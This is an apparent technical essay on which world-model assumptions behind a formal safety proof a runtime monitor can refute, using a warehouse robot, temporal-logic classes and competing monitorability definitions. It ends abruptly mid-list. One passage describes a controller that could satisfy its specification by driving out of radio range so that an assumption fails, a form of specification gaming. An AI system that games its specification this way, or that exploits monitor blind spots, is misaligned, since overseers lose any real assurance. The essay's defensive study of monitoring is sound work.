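# Monitorability of World-Model Assumptions: Which Assumptions Behind a Safety Proof Can Be Refuted at Run Time

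## Safety proofs, their assumptions and what a monitor sees

A safety proof for an autonomous system is a mathematical argument that the system will never do certain harmful things. Engineers cannot carry out such a proof on the physical world directly, so they use a *world model*, a description of the environment with exact rules. The conditions on the environment that the proof relies on are its *assumptions*, and what it establishes if they hold is its *guarantee*. Runtime verification, a branch of computer science, studies what an observer can conclude about a system by watching it run. Its theory bears on whether observation could ever reveal that an assumption is false.

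A robot carries shelves through a warehouse where people also work, and its designers have proved that it never hits anyone. The proof compares the robot's braking distance with the distance a person can cover while it brakes, so it needs a top speed for people. One of its eight assumptions is therefore that nobody in the aisles runs. If somebody does run, the proof is still valid, but it no longer guarantees safety, because it shows only that nothing bad happens if the assumptions hold.

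*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proofs of this kind for powerful AI systems. A verifier would certify that a system meets a safety specification relative to a world model, and the relevant parts of that model should be "auditable or monitorable at run time". Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is funding a programme on the idea until the end of 2027. *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), by the programme's director, Ammann, describes a shift towards tools that AI agents can use to produce formal models and proofs at scale, first for cybersecurity. One of the programme's aims is still to check incoming observations against the model of the environment.

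Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model need not predict everything, in reply to the objection that the world is too complicated for any model to be accurate enough. A model can allow each person a whole set of possible behaviours and require the proof to cover all of them. They add that every other route to safe AI also rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right, but an explicit assumption can still be false, and small errors add up. They calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a proof over n steps will meet its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a robot that takes one step a second, with an ε of one in ten thousand, that lower bound falls to about 37% in under three hours. The robot may well do better than that, but the proof does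 not guarantee it.

The world can also change after the engineers finish their work. After a self-driving car has driven a million miles safely, human drivers may get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. Dalrymple and colleagues use this example against safety records that rest on testing, but it also applies to a proof that assumes a certain style of driving. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that, for robots and vehicles that contain large pretrained models, a verified property of the model gives practical assurance only once somebody has tied it to the requirements of the whole system and to assumptions about the system's environment.

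A safety proof stays conditional on its assumptions for as long as the system runs, so there is reason to monitor them. If a proof assumes that nobody runs, a monitor that detects a person running can raise an alarm, and the operators can stop relying on the proof. But a monitor can do this only for assumptions that observations can refute. For any other assumption, it would raise no alarm whether the assumption were true or false, so the absence of an alarm is not evidence either way.

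### Traces and monitors

A *trace* is the infinite sequence of observations that one run of the system would produce if it went on for ever. For the robot it might begin "aisle clear, aisle clear, person walking, aisle clear". Traces are infinite so that we don't have to fix in advance how long the robot will work. If a run does stop, Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, make its trace infinite by repeating the last state for ever. A monitor only ever sees a *prefix*, which is the finite beginning of a trace, such as the four observations above.

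A *property* is the set of traces that satisfy a given condition. For example, "nobody runs" is the set of all traces in which no observation shows a person running. Defining an assumption this way turns "does the assumption hold?" into "does this trace belong to the set?", which has a precise answer. A *bad prefix* of a property is a prefix after which no continuation can satisfy the property. "Aisle clear, person running" is a bad prefix of "nobody runs" because nothing that happens later can undo the run.

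A *monitor* is a program that reads the trace one observation at a time and gives a verdict after each. In Bollig's lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026), the verdict is "true", "false" or "?", where "?" means that the observations so far don't settle the matter. The monitor for "nobody runs" outputs "?" until the first runner appears and "false" from then on. It never outputs "true", because the next observation might always show a runner. Model checking instead examines every run that a model allows, usually before the system starts work. For agents built on large language models, *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey of 38 studies, found monitoring to be the only approach with demonstrated production deployment, though with guarantees that reach only one step or a few steps ahead.

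A monitor that checks the assumptions of a world model cannot rely on that model to rule out continuations. Bollig's monitors may use a model of the system in this way. In one example, the model allows a single special event in each run, either a harmless one or an error, so a monitor that observes the harmless event can conclude at once that no error will ever occur. The conclusion is sound if the model is right. When the model itself is in doubt, "no continuation" in the definition of a bad prefix must cover every possible sequence of observations, including those the model forbids.

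### Safety, liveness and co-safety

In 1977 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport distinguished requirements that some "bad thing" never happens from requirements that some "good thing" eventually does. Alpern and Schneider gave the distinction the exact form that the field still uses. A *safety property* is a property for which every violating trace has a bad prefix. In symbols, let P be the property, σ a trace and σ[i] its first i observations. Then P is a safety property if, for every σ outside P,

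there is an i such that σ[i]β ∉ P for every infinite continuation β.

"Nobody runs" meets this definition. A *liveness property* has no bad prefix, meaning that for every prefix α there is a continuation β with αβ ∈ P. "A reset eventually comes" is a liveness property because, however long the wait, the next observation could still be a reset. A *co-safety property* is one that, whenever it holds, can be confirmed from some prefix. "A reset eventually comes" is also a co-safety property, since any prefix that contains a reset confirms it. Some authors call co-safety properties "guarantee properties", which is unrelated to the guarantee of a proof.

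Temporal logic is the usual notation for such conditions. In it, □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually" and ¬ means "not". The combination □◇ means "always eventually". At every moment the event is still to come, so it happens infinitely often.

| Condition | In signs | Can a prefix refute it? | Can a prefix confirm it? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever runs | □ ¬running | yes | no | safety |
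| A reset eventually comes | ◇ reset | no | yes | liveness, co-safety |
| The radio signal always comes back | □◇ signal | no | no | liveness |
| The robot starts on its dock | docked (at the first observation) | yes | yes | safety, co-safety |

A monitor can neither confirm nor refute the radio signal condition, because an hour without a signal could end in the next second, and a signal that arrives now could be the last. Alpern and Schneider point out that a "bad thing" has to happen at some identifiable moment, while a "good thing" may consist of infinitely many separate events, which no finite record can contain. The literature has several competing definitions of which conditions are "monitorable".

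The word "safety" has an everyday meaning and a technical one. "Safety proof" uses the everyday meaning, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn in a footnote that they do too. A hospital might reasonably count "the robot eventually delivers the medicine" among its safety requirements, but in the technical sense this is a liveness property rather than a safety property.

### Splitting a property in two

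In practice, many conditions mix the two kinds. Suppose the robot has made an emergency stop, and the proof assumes that the control room will eventually reset the brakes, but not before a worker on the floor has requested a restart. Let each observation be "request", "reset" or "quiet".

A prefix is bad exactly when it contains a reset with no request before it, as in "reset" alone or "quiet, reset". If a prefix contains no reset yet, continuing it with "request, reset" and then quiet forever satisfies the rule. If the first reset in the prefix came after a request, the rule already holds, whatever follows.

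The traces with no bad prefix are those with no reset before the first request, including traces in which no reset ever comes. This set is the *safety closure* of the rule, the smallest safety property that contains the rule. It corresponds to the first half of the rule, "no reset before a request".

The closure adds to the rule only the traces without any reset. All traces with at least one reset form the liveness property "eventually a reset". A trace satisfies the original rule if and only if it belongs to both the closure and this liveness property.

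Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let P be the property, C its safety closure, and L the set of all traces except those in C but not in P. The traces in both C and L are exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because every prefix has a continuation in L. If some continuation of a prefix satisfies P, that continuation is in L. If none does, the prefix is bad for P, so all its continuations lie outside C and are therefore in L. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) proved the theorem differently in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* and checked their proof with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

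Only the safety closure, C, matters for a monitor. The best possible monitor for an assumption outputs "false" as soon as the observations show that the trace lies outside C, and it can't output "false" for any other reason. If the control room leaves the robot standing forever, the control room breaks the rule, but the monitor keeps outputting "?".

Alpern and Schneider also proved that, as long as there are at least two different observations, every property is the intersection of two *liveness* properties. This holds even for a safety property such as "nobody runs". The first liveness property is "nobody runs, or from some point on the robot observes only clear aisles". The second is "nobody runs, or from some point on the robot observes only blocked aisles". No prefix refutes either property, because an endless series of clear or blocked aisles could always begin with the next observation.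 But no trace can end in both ways, so a trace that satisfies both properties contains no runner, and the first runner observed refutes their conjunction. Somebody who sorts assumptions one by one can therefore label two of them irrefutable and miss that observations could refute them together.

### Distance between traces

The literature on monitoring often expresses these ideas geometrically, treating two traces as close if they agree for a long time. Amjad and colleagues define the distance between two different traces as 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the number of observations the traces share before they first differ. The distance from a trace to itself is 0. Traces that agree on three observations and differ on the fourth are 1/8 apart, and traces that first differ after twenty shared observations are about one millionth apart.

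Some traces satisfy the reset rule with a request, then k quiet observations, then a reset. As k grows, these traces approach the trace with a request and then quiet forever, and their distance from it is 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾. That limit trace violates the rule. A set of traces is *closed* if it contains every trace that its members approach in this way, so the rule is not closed. Adding the missing limits gives its safety closure.

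Safety properties are the closed sets of traces. If a violating trace has a bad prefix of length n, it shares at most its first n − 1 observations with any satisfying trace, so its distance from every satisfying trace is at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾. If it has no bad prefix, there are satisfying traces arbitrarily close to it. Co-safety properties are the open sets, which contain, along with each trace, all traces sufficiently close to it. Liveness properties are the *dense* sets, which have members arbitrarily close to every trace. Only the set of all traces is both closed and dense, as Alpern and Schneider note, so an assumption that is both a safety and a liveness property rules nothing out.

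The distance between two traces depends only on how many observations it takes to tell them apart, not on how serious the difference is. If two runs of the robot agree for a thousand observations and then differ, the distance between them is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, even if only one of them includes a collision.

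## Writing the assumptions down as sets of traces

A safety proof is about a model, and only its assumptions connect it to a real robot. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the connection as an implication:

model-level guarantee and assumption ⇒ real-world guarantee.

For the warehouse robot, the model-level guarantee is that the robot in the model always stops before it reaches a person. The real-world guarantee is that this robot, in this warehouse, hits nobody. The assumption is whatever must be true of the warehouse for the first guarantee to imply the second.

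In this scheme an assumption can involve the real system, the conditions it meets in operation, the model, and the material used to build the model, such as training data and calibration logs. "No distribution shift" involves all four, because it means that observations in operation follow the same distribution as the data used to build the model. A monitor observes only a prefix of one trace. Before we can ask whether a monitor could refute an assumption, we have to rewrite the assumption as a set of traces, and for some assumptions no such set exists.

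### From the proof to a list

Some assumptions are easy to find because they enter the proof as numbers. Suppose the robot drives at 2 m/s and the coefficient of friction between its wheels and the floor is 0.4. Friction then limits its braking to about 3.9 m/s², so it needs roughly half a second and half a metre to stop. A person walking towards it at 2 m/s covers another metre in that time. If we ignore reaction time, the robot stops soon enough if it starts to brake when the person is a little over 1.5 m away, provided that the coefficient is at least 0.4 and the person is no faster than 2 m/s. With a coefficient of 0.2, it would need twice the distance.

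Industrial safety standards contain assumptions of this kind. ISO 13855, which governs how far a sensor's detection zone must be from a dangerous machine, sets the approach speed at 1.6 m/s for a walking person and 2 m/s for a reaching hand or arm, according to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). These speeds are fixed values for the calculation, and people can move faster.

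Other assumptions are harder to spot, and some should not be on the list at all. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, states a deliberately empty theorem: if a controller exists that keeps the robot in the safe region, then the robot stays in the safe region under that controller. He finds the same logic in published safety arguments that never check whether the motors and brakes can deliver what the controller commands. In his example, a vehicle touching a wall while moving towards it at the speed of light counts as safe if we assume that a safe controller exists. The warehouse list should therefore not include "the robot can always stop in time". The proof has to establish that from assumptions about the brakes, the floor and the people. Kim adds that among moving obstacles, even a robot that could halt instantly needs an explicit assumption about its environment, such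 as a limit on the obstacles' speed.

*Planning to Stop* (2026), a robotics paper, lists six assumptions behind its guarantees. One is that the robot's tracking, delays and braking all stay within a stated range. Another is that the robot's evidence about its surroundings covers all the space that is actually occupied. A third is that the verifier's own calculations are sound, which is a matter for a software audit and not a condition on the environment. The assumption about tracking, delays and braking combines several assumptions, and it helps to separate them because a monitor may be able to refute one but not another. The designers should also keep the combined version, in case observations can refute only the combination.

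The proof and the monitor should use the same list of assumptions. In *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) verified a system against a formal description of its environment, then compared the same description with the real environment at run time.

### How engineers state their assumptions

Li and colleagues surveyed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on *cyber-physical systems*, which are computer-controlled physical systems such as robots and vehicles. Of the papers, 43 dealt with verification, 36 with control and 25 with run-time assurance. The team extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, looking for the word "assume" and phrases such as "provided that". They gave each assumption one or more of 14 subject tags, tried to write it as a formula, and noted which of 21 language features the formula needed.

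Li and colleagues assigned 637 subject tags, of which 53.8% concern modelling, for example whether the model is faithful to the machine. External constraints account for 19.0% and physical conditions for 18.7%. Only 8.5% concern sensing and perception, which is a problem for anyone building a monitor, because a monitor has only sensor data. Li and colleagues suspect that accurate sensing is an unstated assumption in many analyses.

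Of the 2,299 language features counted, about 3% are temporal logic and 14.1% are terms for uncertainty (probabilities, distributions and statistics). Assumptions can also describe behaviour over time without using temporal logic, so the 3% figure understates how many do. For example, *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) assumes that a disturbance stays below a known bound "for all t ≥ 0", which is an "always" condition written without the □ operator. Still, anyone who wants sets of traces will usually have to derive them from formulas that were not written for that purpose.

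The percentages cover the assumptions that authors write down, which may differ from those their proofs need. The team picked papers by keyword and kept those with explicit guarantees, and they think this over-represents modelling and verification. They also warn that they may have counted some assumptions about sensors under their broadest tag, system abstraction, and that authors short of space may leave assumptions out.

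### What "falsifiable" can mean

Li and colleagues require an assumption to be satisfiable and falsifiable. They left out statements such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably", which nothing could violate because nobody has said what unreasonable behaviour would be. This filter is sensible for a survey, but an assumption can pass it even if somebody watching a single run would never notice a violation. For example, "a reset eventually comes" passes because a control room that never resets anything makes it false, but no prefix of a run refutes it.

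The philosopher Karl Popper made falsifiability his test of whether a theory is scientific. In his account, a "basic statement" can falsify a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives its form as "There is an X at Y". It reports a particular thing at a particular place and time, and other people can check it. A bad prefix plays much the same role for a monitor, since it records particular observations at particular steps. Popper's view also explains why a monitor cannot refute "a reset eventually comes". This is a claim that something exists at some time, and seeing no reset so far does not show that none will come later. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* makes the same point about places, where failing to find a unicorn in one does not show that there are none elsewhere.

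But scientists, unlike a monitor, can repeat an experiment, change the conditions or build a better instrument. Popper thought that Copernicus's theory at first made no predictions that could have falsified it, and that later astronomers found ways to test it. A monitor has only one run and the robot's sensors, so it can falsify an assumption only if at least one trace has a bad prefix. Even then, other traces that violate the assumption may have no bad prefix.

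Popper also accepted that an apparent counterexample may be a measurement error, so people have to decide whether to accept it. If the robot's scanner registers a person at 2.3 m/s, the reading refutes "people move at no more than 2 m/s" only if the scanner measured the speed correctly. Designers can avoid this dependence on the scanner by making the assumption about *measured* speed, but then the proof needs a separate assumption that connects measured speed to real speed.

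### Three kinds of ignorance about the environment

How hard it is to write an assumption down depends on what the designers don't know. *Introspective Environment Modeling* (Seshia, 2019) distinguishes uncertainty about parameters, dynamics and variables.

With uncertainty about *parameters*, the designers know which quantities matter and how they change, but not the values of some constants. They can write a formula with an unknown constant, such as "wheel slip never exceeds c". Each value of c gives a definite set of traces. If nobody supplies a value, the assumption becomes "there is some c that wheel slip never exceeds". This is the union of all those sets, so it contains every trace on which slip has any limit. Engineers use both versions, and "the disturbance is bounded" could mean either, although the two sets of traces are very different. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup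 Control Barrier Functions* requires a known limit on disturbances and suggests computing it from simulations or test data. Sawarkar and Jagtap (2025), in *Approximation-Free Control Barrier Functions for Prescribed-Time Reach-Avoid of Unknown Systems*, assume a disturbance that is "unknown but bounded" and count not having to estimate the bound as an advantage.

Uncertainty about *dynamics*, where the designers know the variables but not the rules by which they change, is harder to deal with. For example, no one has equations for how people walk through a warehouse. The designers can still write a property in the way Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, by allowing every movement up to 2 m/s, however odd. This makes the robot cautious, since it must brake for people who would never have stepped in front of it.

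With uncertainty about *variables*, the designers don't know what objects are in the environment, so they can't say what an observation should contain. "The robot keeps its distance from every object" refers to objects that nobody can list. In an example with a self-driving car that other cars may cut in front of, Seshia replaces this kind of condition with one on the objects that the sensors detect, over a short stretch of time. The replacement is sound only if it implies the original condition over that stretch, as it does in his example, where the sensor covers the whole scene. In a warehouse, a person hidden behind a shelf does not appear in the trace, so the proof must also assume that the scanner detects everyone near enough to matter.

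Seshia therefore states assumptions in terms of the system's own state, its sensor readings and its commands. A trace of the warehouse robot will contain the same three things.

### The warehouse robot and its eight assumptions

The robot makes one observation a second. Each observation contains the robot's state and commands, the measured speed of every person the scanner detects, the current wheel slip, and whether the latest range reading arrived or was lost. It also contains any message to or from a remote operator. When the robot meets something it can't identify, it stops and sends the operator a request, and sends no further request until it gets an answer. The designers' proof relies on eight assumptions. In the table, "→" means "if … then", and ◇≤3 means "within three steps".

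| | Assumption | More exactly | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People move at no more than 2 m/s | □ (every measured speed ≤ 2 m/s) | one trace |
| 2 | The operator answers each request within 3 steps | □ (request → ◇≤3 answer) | one trace |
| 3 | The operator answers each request eventually | □ (request → ◇ answer) | one trace |
| 4 | Wheel slip stays below some constant that nobody has stated | for some c, □ (slip < c) | one trace |
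| 5 | In the long run, at most 1% of range readings are lost | the limiting share of lost readings is ≤ 0.01 | one trace |
| 6 | Readings are lost independently with probability 0.01 | n readings with k losses have probability 0.01ᵏ × 0.99ⁿ⁻ᵏ, in any order | probability |
| 7 | Floor friction, which no sensor measures, is at least 0.4 | friction ≥ 0.4, with friction absent from the trace | hidden quantity |
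| 8 | People would walk the same way if the robot took another route | for any two routes, people's paths are the same | several runs |

Each of assumptions 1 to 5 is a set of traces, so one complete trace would settle whether the assumption holds. Assumption 1 is a set of traces only because it is about the measured speeds of detected people. Every trace that satisfies assumption 2 also satisfies assumption 3, which sets no deadline.

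Software that generates robot controllers from logical specifications often restricts the form of such conditions. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) uses a format in which an assumption about the environment must describe the start, hold at every step (□) or hold again and again (□◇). Assumption 3 fits if the designers add one bit of memory that records whether a request is still open. It then reads "again and again, no request is open". In this format, a controller can sometimes meet its specification by making an assumption false. If the robot is required to finish its deliveries provided that the operator answers, it could drive out of radio range after each request and would then not have to finish them. Conner and colleagues check whether a specification allows this, and separately audit the controllers that the software produces.

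If Lₙ is the number of losses among the first n readings, assumption 5 allows Lₙ/n to exceed 1% for a while, but for every threshold above 1%, the ratio must eventually stay below that threshold. Li and colleagues mention a proof with a different rule, which allows at most k losses in every window of m readings. With k = 1 and m = 100, that rule also keeps the long-run share of losses at or below 1%, but it is much stricter. For example, a robot that loses its first fifty readings and none afterwards satisfies assumption 5 but breaks the window rule.

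**A condition on probabilities.** Assumption 6 gives every prefix a probability, whereas a set of traces either contains a trace or doesn't. Under assumption 6, ten readings in a row all arrive with a probability of about 90% and all go missing with a probability of 10⁻²⁰. If "probability 0.01" means that one reading in a hundred is lost over the long run, as in frequency theories, then this part of assumption 6 resembles assumption 5. But assumption 6 also requires the losses to be independent. A scanner that drops exactly every hundredth reading satisfies assumption 5, but its losses are perfectly predictable. Published proofs also use assumptions like this one. *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (Yang, Lee and Han, 2025) assumes that each recorded path of a moving obstacle is an independent draw from one distribution.

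The robot could produce the same trace on a floor with friction 0.3 as on one with friction 0.5, for example if it never has to brake hard. Assumption 7 is therefore a condition on both the trace and the friction, which the trace doesn't include. To turn it into a set of traces, the designers would need a model that links friction to something the robot does record, such as how quickly it slows down.

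Assumption 8 is a condition on more than one run. It compares what people did with what they would have done if the robot had gone another way, and only one of those two runs takes place. Yang and colleagues make a similar assumption, under the heading "Obstacles Non-interacting with Agent", that an obstacle's future movements, given its own past, do not depend on where the robot has been. They say the assumption is common in robot planning. It lets designers collect data on people's movements once and keep using the data after they change the robot's route.

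Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* that people do react. A pedestrian who would cross in front of a slow car may wait if the car accelerates, so a guarantee based on data from the old way of driving may fail for the new one. They assume instead that if the planned controls change by some amount, people's positions change by at most a constant times that amount. This is more believable than no reaction at all, but it still compares runs under two different plans, which makes it a condition on several traces taken together, or what computer scientists call a *hyperproperty*.

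## Deciding whether a finite trace could refute an assumption

Once the designers have written an assumption as a set of traces, they can work out, before the robot moves, whether a monitor could ever refute it. They need to know whether the set has any bad prefixes and, if so, whether every violating trace has one. Researchers in runtime verification more often ask whether a property is "monitorable", a term with several definitions. Under the most common one, a property can be monitorable even though no observation could refute it.

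### Six classes of properties

In *Refining the Safety–Liveness Classification of Temporal Properties According to Monitorability* (2018), Peled and Havelund sort properties by the verdicts a finite observation can support. A property is *always refutable* if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix, *sometimes refutable* if some violating traces have one and others don't, and *never refutable* if no trace has one. The always refutable properties are the safety properties, and the never refutable ones are the liveness properties.

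Another three classes concern confirmation. A *good prefix* is one whose continuations all satisfy the property. A property is *always*, *sometimes* or *never confirmable* if all, only some, or none of the traces that satisfy it have a good prefix. Peled and Havelund write "finitely satisfiable" instead of "confirmable". The always confirmable properties are the co-safety properties.

This gives nine combinations, all of which occur. *On monitoring linear temporal properties* (Havelund and Peled, 2023) gives a formula for each, and the table uses conditions from the warehouse in those formulas. The sign ○ means "at the next observation", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or".

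| | Always confirmable | Sometimes confirmable | Never confirmable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refutable | ○ docked | docked ∨ □ ¬running | □ ¬running |
| Sometimes refutable | docked ∧ ◇ reset | (docked ∨ □◇ signal) ∧ ○ clear | ◇ reset ∧ □ ¬running |
| Never refutable | ◇ reset | □ ¬running ∨ ◇ reset | □◇ signal |

A robot that starts away from its dock refutes the assumption "the robot starts on its dock, and a reset eventually comes" at the first observation. A robot that starts on its dock and never gets a reset also violates the assumption, but no prefix shows the violation. A blocked aisle at the second observation refutes the formula in the middle of the table, and a docked start followed by a clear aisle confirms it. If the robot starts away from its dock and then sees a clear aisle, the formula's truth depends on whether the signal keeps coming back, which no prefix can settle.

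Only trivial conditions belong to two refutability classes or two confirmability classes. A condition that every trace satisfies is both always and never refutable, because no trace violates it. Likewise, a condition that no trace satisfies is both always and never confirmable.

### Competing definitions of "monitorable"

Pnueli and Zaks gave one of the first definitions of monitorability in 2006. As Gorostiaga and Sánchez restate it in *Monitorability of Expressive Verdicts*, a property is monitorable after a given prefix if some finite extension of that prefix is good or bad. This leaves open when the property itself is monitorable. In *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019) distinguish two readings, one requiring the condition to hold after at least one prefix and the other after every prefix. They think the first reading is closer to what Pnueli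 and Zaks intended, but the second became standard.

The first reading gives *weak monitorability*, which means that a verdict is possible on at least one trace. The second gives the definition of Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart. They call a prefix *ugly* if no finite extension of it is good or bad, so that a monitor would output "?" forever. They call a property *monitorable* if it has no ugly prefixes, and from here on "monitorable" without a qualifier has this meaning. An undecided prefix need not be ugly. For example, "aisle clear, aisle clear" leaves "nobody runs" undecided, but a runner could still appear and refute it.

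Amjad and colleagues separate the two readings with the formula □◇a ∨ ○b, "a happens infinitely often, or b happens at the second observation". If b happens at the second observation, the formula is true whatever follows, so a verdict is possible and the formula is weakly monitorable. Otherwise, only the infinite behaviour of a matters, so every longer prefix is ugly and the formula is not monitorable. Havelund and Peled call a property weakly monitorable only if it has some ugly prefixes, whereas Amjad and colleagues also apply the term to monitorable properties.

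We can compare the definitions compactly using the distance between traces. The *interior* of a property contains the traces that have a good prefix, and its safety closure contains the traces that have no bad prefix. The *boundary* is the closure minus the interior, so it contains the traces that have neither a good nor a bad prefix. Traces that satisfy the property and traces that violate it both lie arbitrarily close to each boundary trace.

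| Name | Condition on prefixes | Geometric form |
|---|---|---|
| Good-monitorable | some prefix is good | the interior is not empty |
| Bad-monitorable | some prefix is bad | the closure is not the set of all traces |
| Weakly monitorable | some prefix is good or bad | the boundary is not the set of all traces |
| Monitorable | every prefix has a good or bad extension | the boundary is nowhere dense |
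| Strongly monitorable | every trace has a good or bad prefix | the boundary is empty |

By convention, Amjad and colleagues also count the empty property as good-monitorable and the set of all traces as bad-monitorable.

Diekert and Leucker established the fourth line in 2014. A set of traces is *nowhere dense* if every prefix has an extension that begins no trace in the set. If a prefix has a good or bad extension, no boundary trace begins with that extension. Conversely, if no boundary trace begins with some extension v, then every trace that begins with v has a good or bad prefix, so we can reach a verdict by following any such trace far enough. The boundary of □◇a ∨ ○b is not nowhere dense, because it contains every trace without b at the second observation, and so every extension of a prefix that lacks b there begins some boundary trace.

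Amjad and colleagues arranged the definitions in a lattice and proved the relations between them in Isabelle/HOL. The lowest class, the strongly monitorable properties, consists of the properties that are both safety and co-safety. The safety properties and the co-safety properties are above it, followed by the *obligation properties* (all combinations of safety and co-safety properties with "and" and "or"), the monitorable properties, and finally the weakly monitorable properties. Each class is strictly larger than the one below it. Safety properties are also bad-monitorable, co-safety properties are also good-monitorable, and a property is weakly monitorable exactly when it is good-monitorable or bad-monitorable.

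Every safety property is monitorable. If all continuations of a prefix satisfy the property, the prefix is good. If some continuation violates the property, that continuation has a bad prefix, so following it leads to a verdict. Some monitorable properties are not obligation properties, which means that no combination of safety and co-safety properties expresses them. One example is "the signal always comes back, or somebody eventually retires the robot." It is monitorable because retirement would confirm it and could always come next.

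Specialists have made mistakes here. Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier proposed a definition of monitorability that they said coincided with safety properties, co-safety properties and the union of the two. Aceto and colleagues showed that the definition also admits "success occurs infinitely often", which is neither a safety nor a co-safety property.

### What a monitor promises

Aceto and colleagues order the definitions by how much they require of the monitor. The minimum is *soundness*: the monitor never gives a wrong verdict. A program that always outputs "?" is sound for every property, so soundness alone excludes no property. An *informative* monitor must also reach a verdict on at least one trace, which corresponds to weak monitorability. A *persistently informative* monitor must be able to reach a verdict on some extension of every finite trace, which corresponds to the definition of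 Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart. A stronger requirement is that the monitor detect every violation, which is possible exactly for safety properties, or every satisfaction, which is possible exactly for co-safety properties; a *complete* monitor must detect both.

Their traces may be finite as well as infinite, and even the empty trace counts as a whole run. A complete monitor must therefore give an irrevocable verdict before any event occurs. Only the property that every trace satisfies and the property that no trace satisfies allow this. If all traces were infinite, "the robot starts on its dock" would also have a complete monitor.

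All these definitions require verdicts to be final. If a monitor may revise its verdicts, it can give one on any property, but the verdict may mean little. Amjad and colleagues describe a light that flashes on and off forever. One well-known method gives a provisional verdict on "the light is on infinitely often" by treating the run as if it had just stopped. The verdict is then "true so far" whenever the light was on at the last observation and "false so far" whenever it was off, although the light behaves the same way throughout.

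For an assumption behind a safety proof, a monitor's guarantees about violations matter most. Aceto and colleagues define these separately from guarantees about satisfactions, so a monitor can be informative for violations or complete for violations. A designer who asks only whether an assumption is monitorable misses this distinction.

### The right test for an assumption

The assumption "a reset eventually comes" is monitorable, but it can never be refuted because it is a liveness property. Whatever the robot has observed so far, the next observation could be a reset, which would confirm the assumption. The traces without a reset, which are all the violations, form the property's boundary. This boundary is nowhere dense, so the property still meets the definition of monitorability.

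The same problem arises with any assumption that is both a co-safety and a liveness property. If a software tool reports that such an assumption is monitorable and the designers install the monitor, a year without alarms gives them no evidence about whether the assumption is false.

The standard definition suits its purpose, which is to avoid running monitors that can never reach a verdict. Someone testing whether a system meets a requirement wants to know about success as well as failure. Confirming an assumption also has some value, since the designers no longer have to take it on trust. But the proof is in danger when an assumption fails, and a monitor that can only confirm the assumption cannot detect that failure.

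Designers who rely on this definition can also discard a useful check. "The robot starts on its dock, and the signal always comes back" is not monitorable, because every prefix that starts on the dock is ugly. But if the robot starts anywhere else, the first observation refutes the assumption. Havelund and Peled (2023) note in *Monitorability for Runtime Verification* that practitioners commonly concentrate on safety properties, for which a monitor can detect every failure in finite time. For assumptions, this practice avoids the co-safety trap but leaves out every assumption that is only sometimes refutable.

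A better test uses the safety closure. Let A be the assumption and C its closure.

1. If C contains all traces, A is never refutable.
2. If C leaves out some traces and is equal to A, A is always refutable.
3. If C leaves out some traces but is larger than A, A is sometimes refutable. The traces in C but not in A are the violations that no monitor can detect.

The test works because a prefix refutes A if and only if it refutes C, as Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022) prove in *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now*.

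For "a reset eventually comes", C is the set of all traces. For "the robot starts on its dock, and the signal always comes back", C is the set of traces in which the robot starts on its dock. The undetectable violations of this second assumption are the runs that start on the dock and permanently lose the signal. When an assumption is a temporal-logic formula, a program can compute C and make both comparisons.

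An assumption that is refutable at the start may stop being refutable during the run. An example is the earlier rule that the control room eventually resets the brakes, but not before a worker has requested a restart. Once a worker has made a request, nothing can refute the rule. A monitor that prints "?" both before and after the request does not show this change.

Ciccone and colleagues therefore add three verdicts to "true", "false" and "?". The first means that refutation is no longer possible, the second that confirmation is no longer possible, and the third that neither is possible, so the monitor can stop. For the reset rule, the monitor prints "?" until the first request and then reports that refutation is no longer possible. If a reset follows, it prints "true". Operators who see that refutation is no longer possible know that the lack of an alarm is no longer evidence for the assumption.

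### The first three warehouse assumptions

Assumption 1 is that every measured speed is at most 2 m/s. Any violating trace contains a reading above 2 m/s, and the prefix ending with that reading is bad, so the assumption is always refutable. It is never confirmable, because the next person could exceed 2 m/s. Gorostiaga and Sánchez extend the six classes to monitors whose verdicts are numbers, and ask which values a finite observation can rule out. If the highest reading so far is 1.8 m/s, it rules out every speed limit below 1.8 m/s but not the limit of 2 m/s, so operators can see how little margin remains.

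Assumption 2, that the operator answers each request within three steps, is also always refutable and never confirmable. A prefix is bad if it contains a request and the next three observations, and none of the four includes an answer. Every violation has such a prefix. Even a long record of prompt answers cannot confirm the assumption, because the next request could go unanswered.

Assumption 3 drops the deadline and requires only that the operator eventually answer each request, □(request → ◇ answer). No prefix can refute or confirm it.

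- To violate the assumption, continue u with silence forever if a request is open. If none is open, continue with one new request and then silence forever.
- To satisfy it, continue u with an answer and then no further requests.

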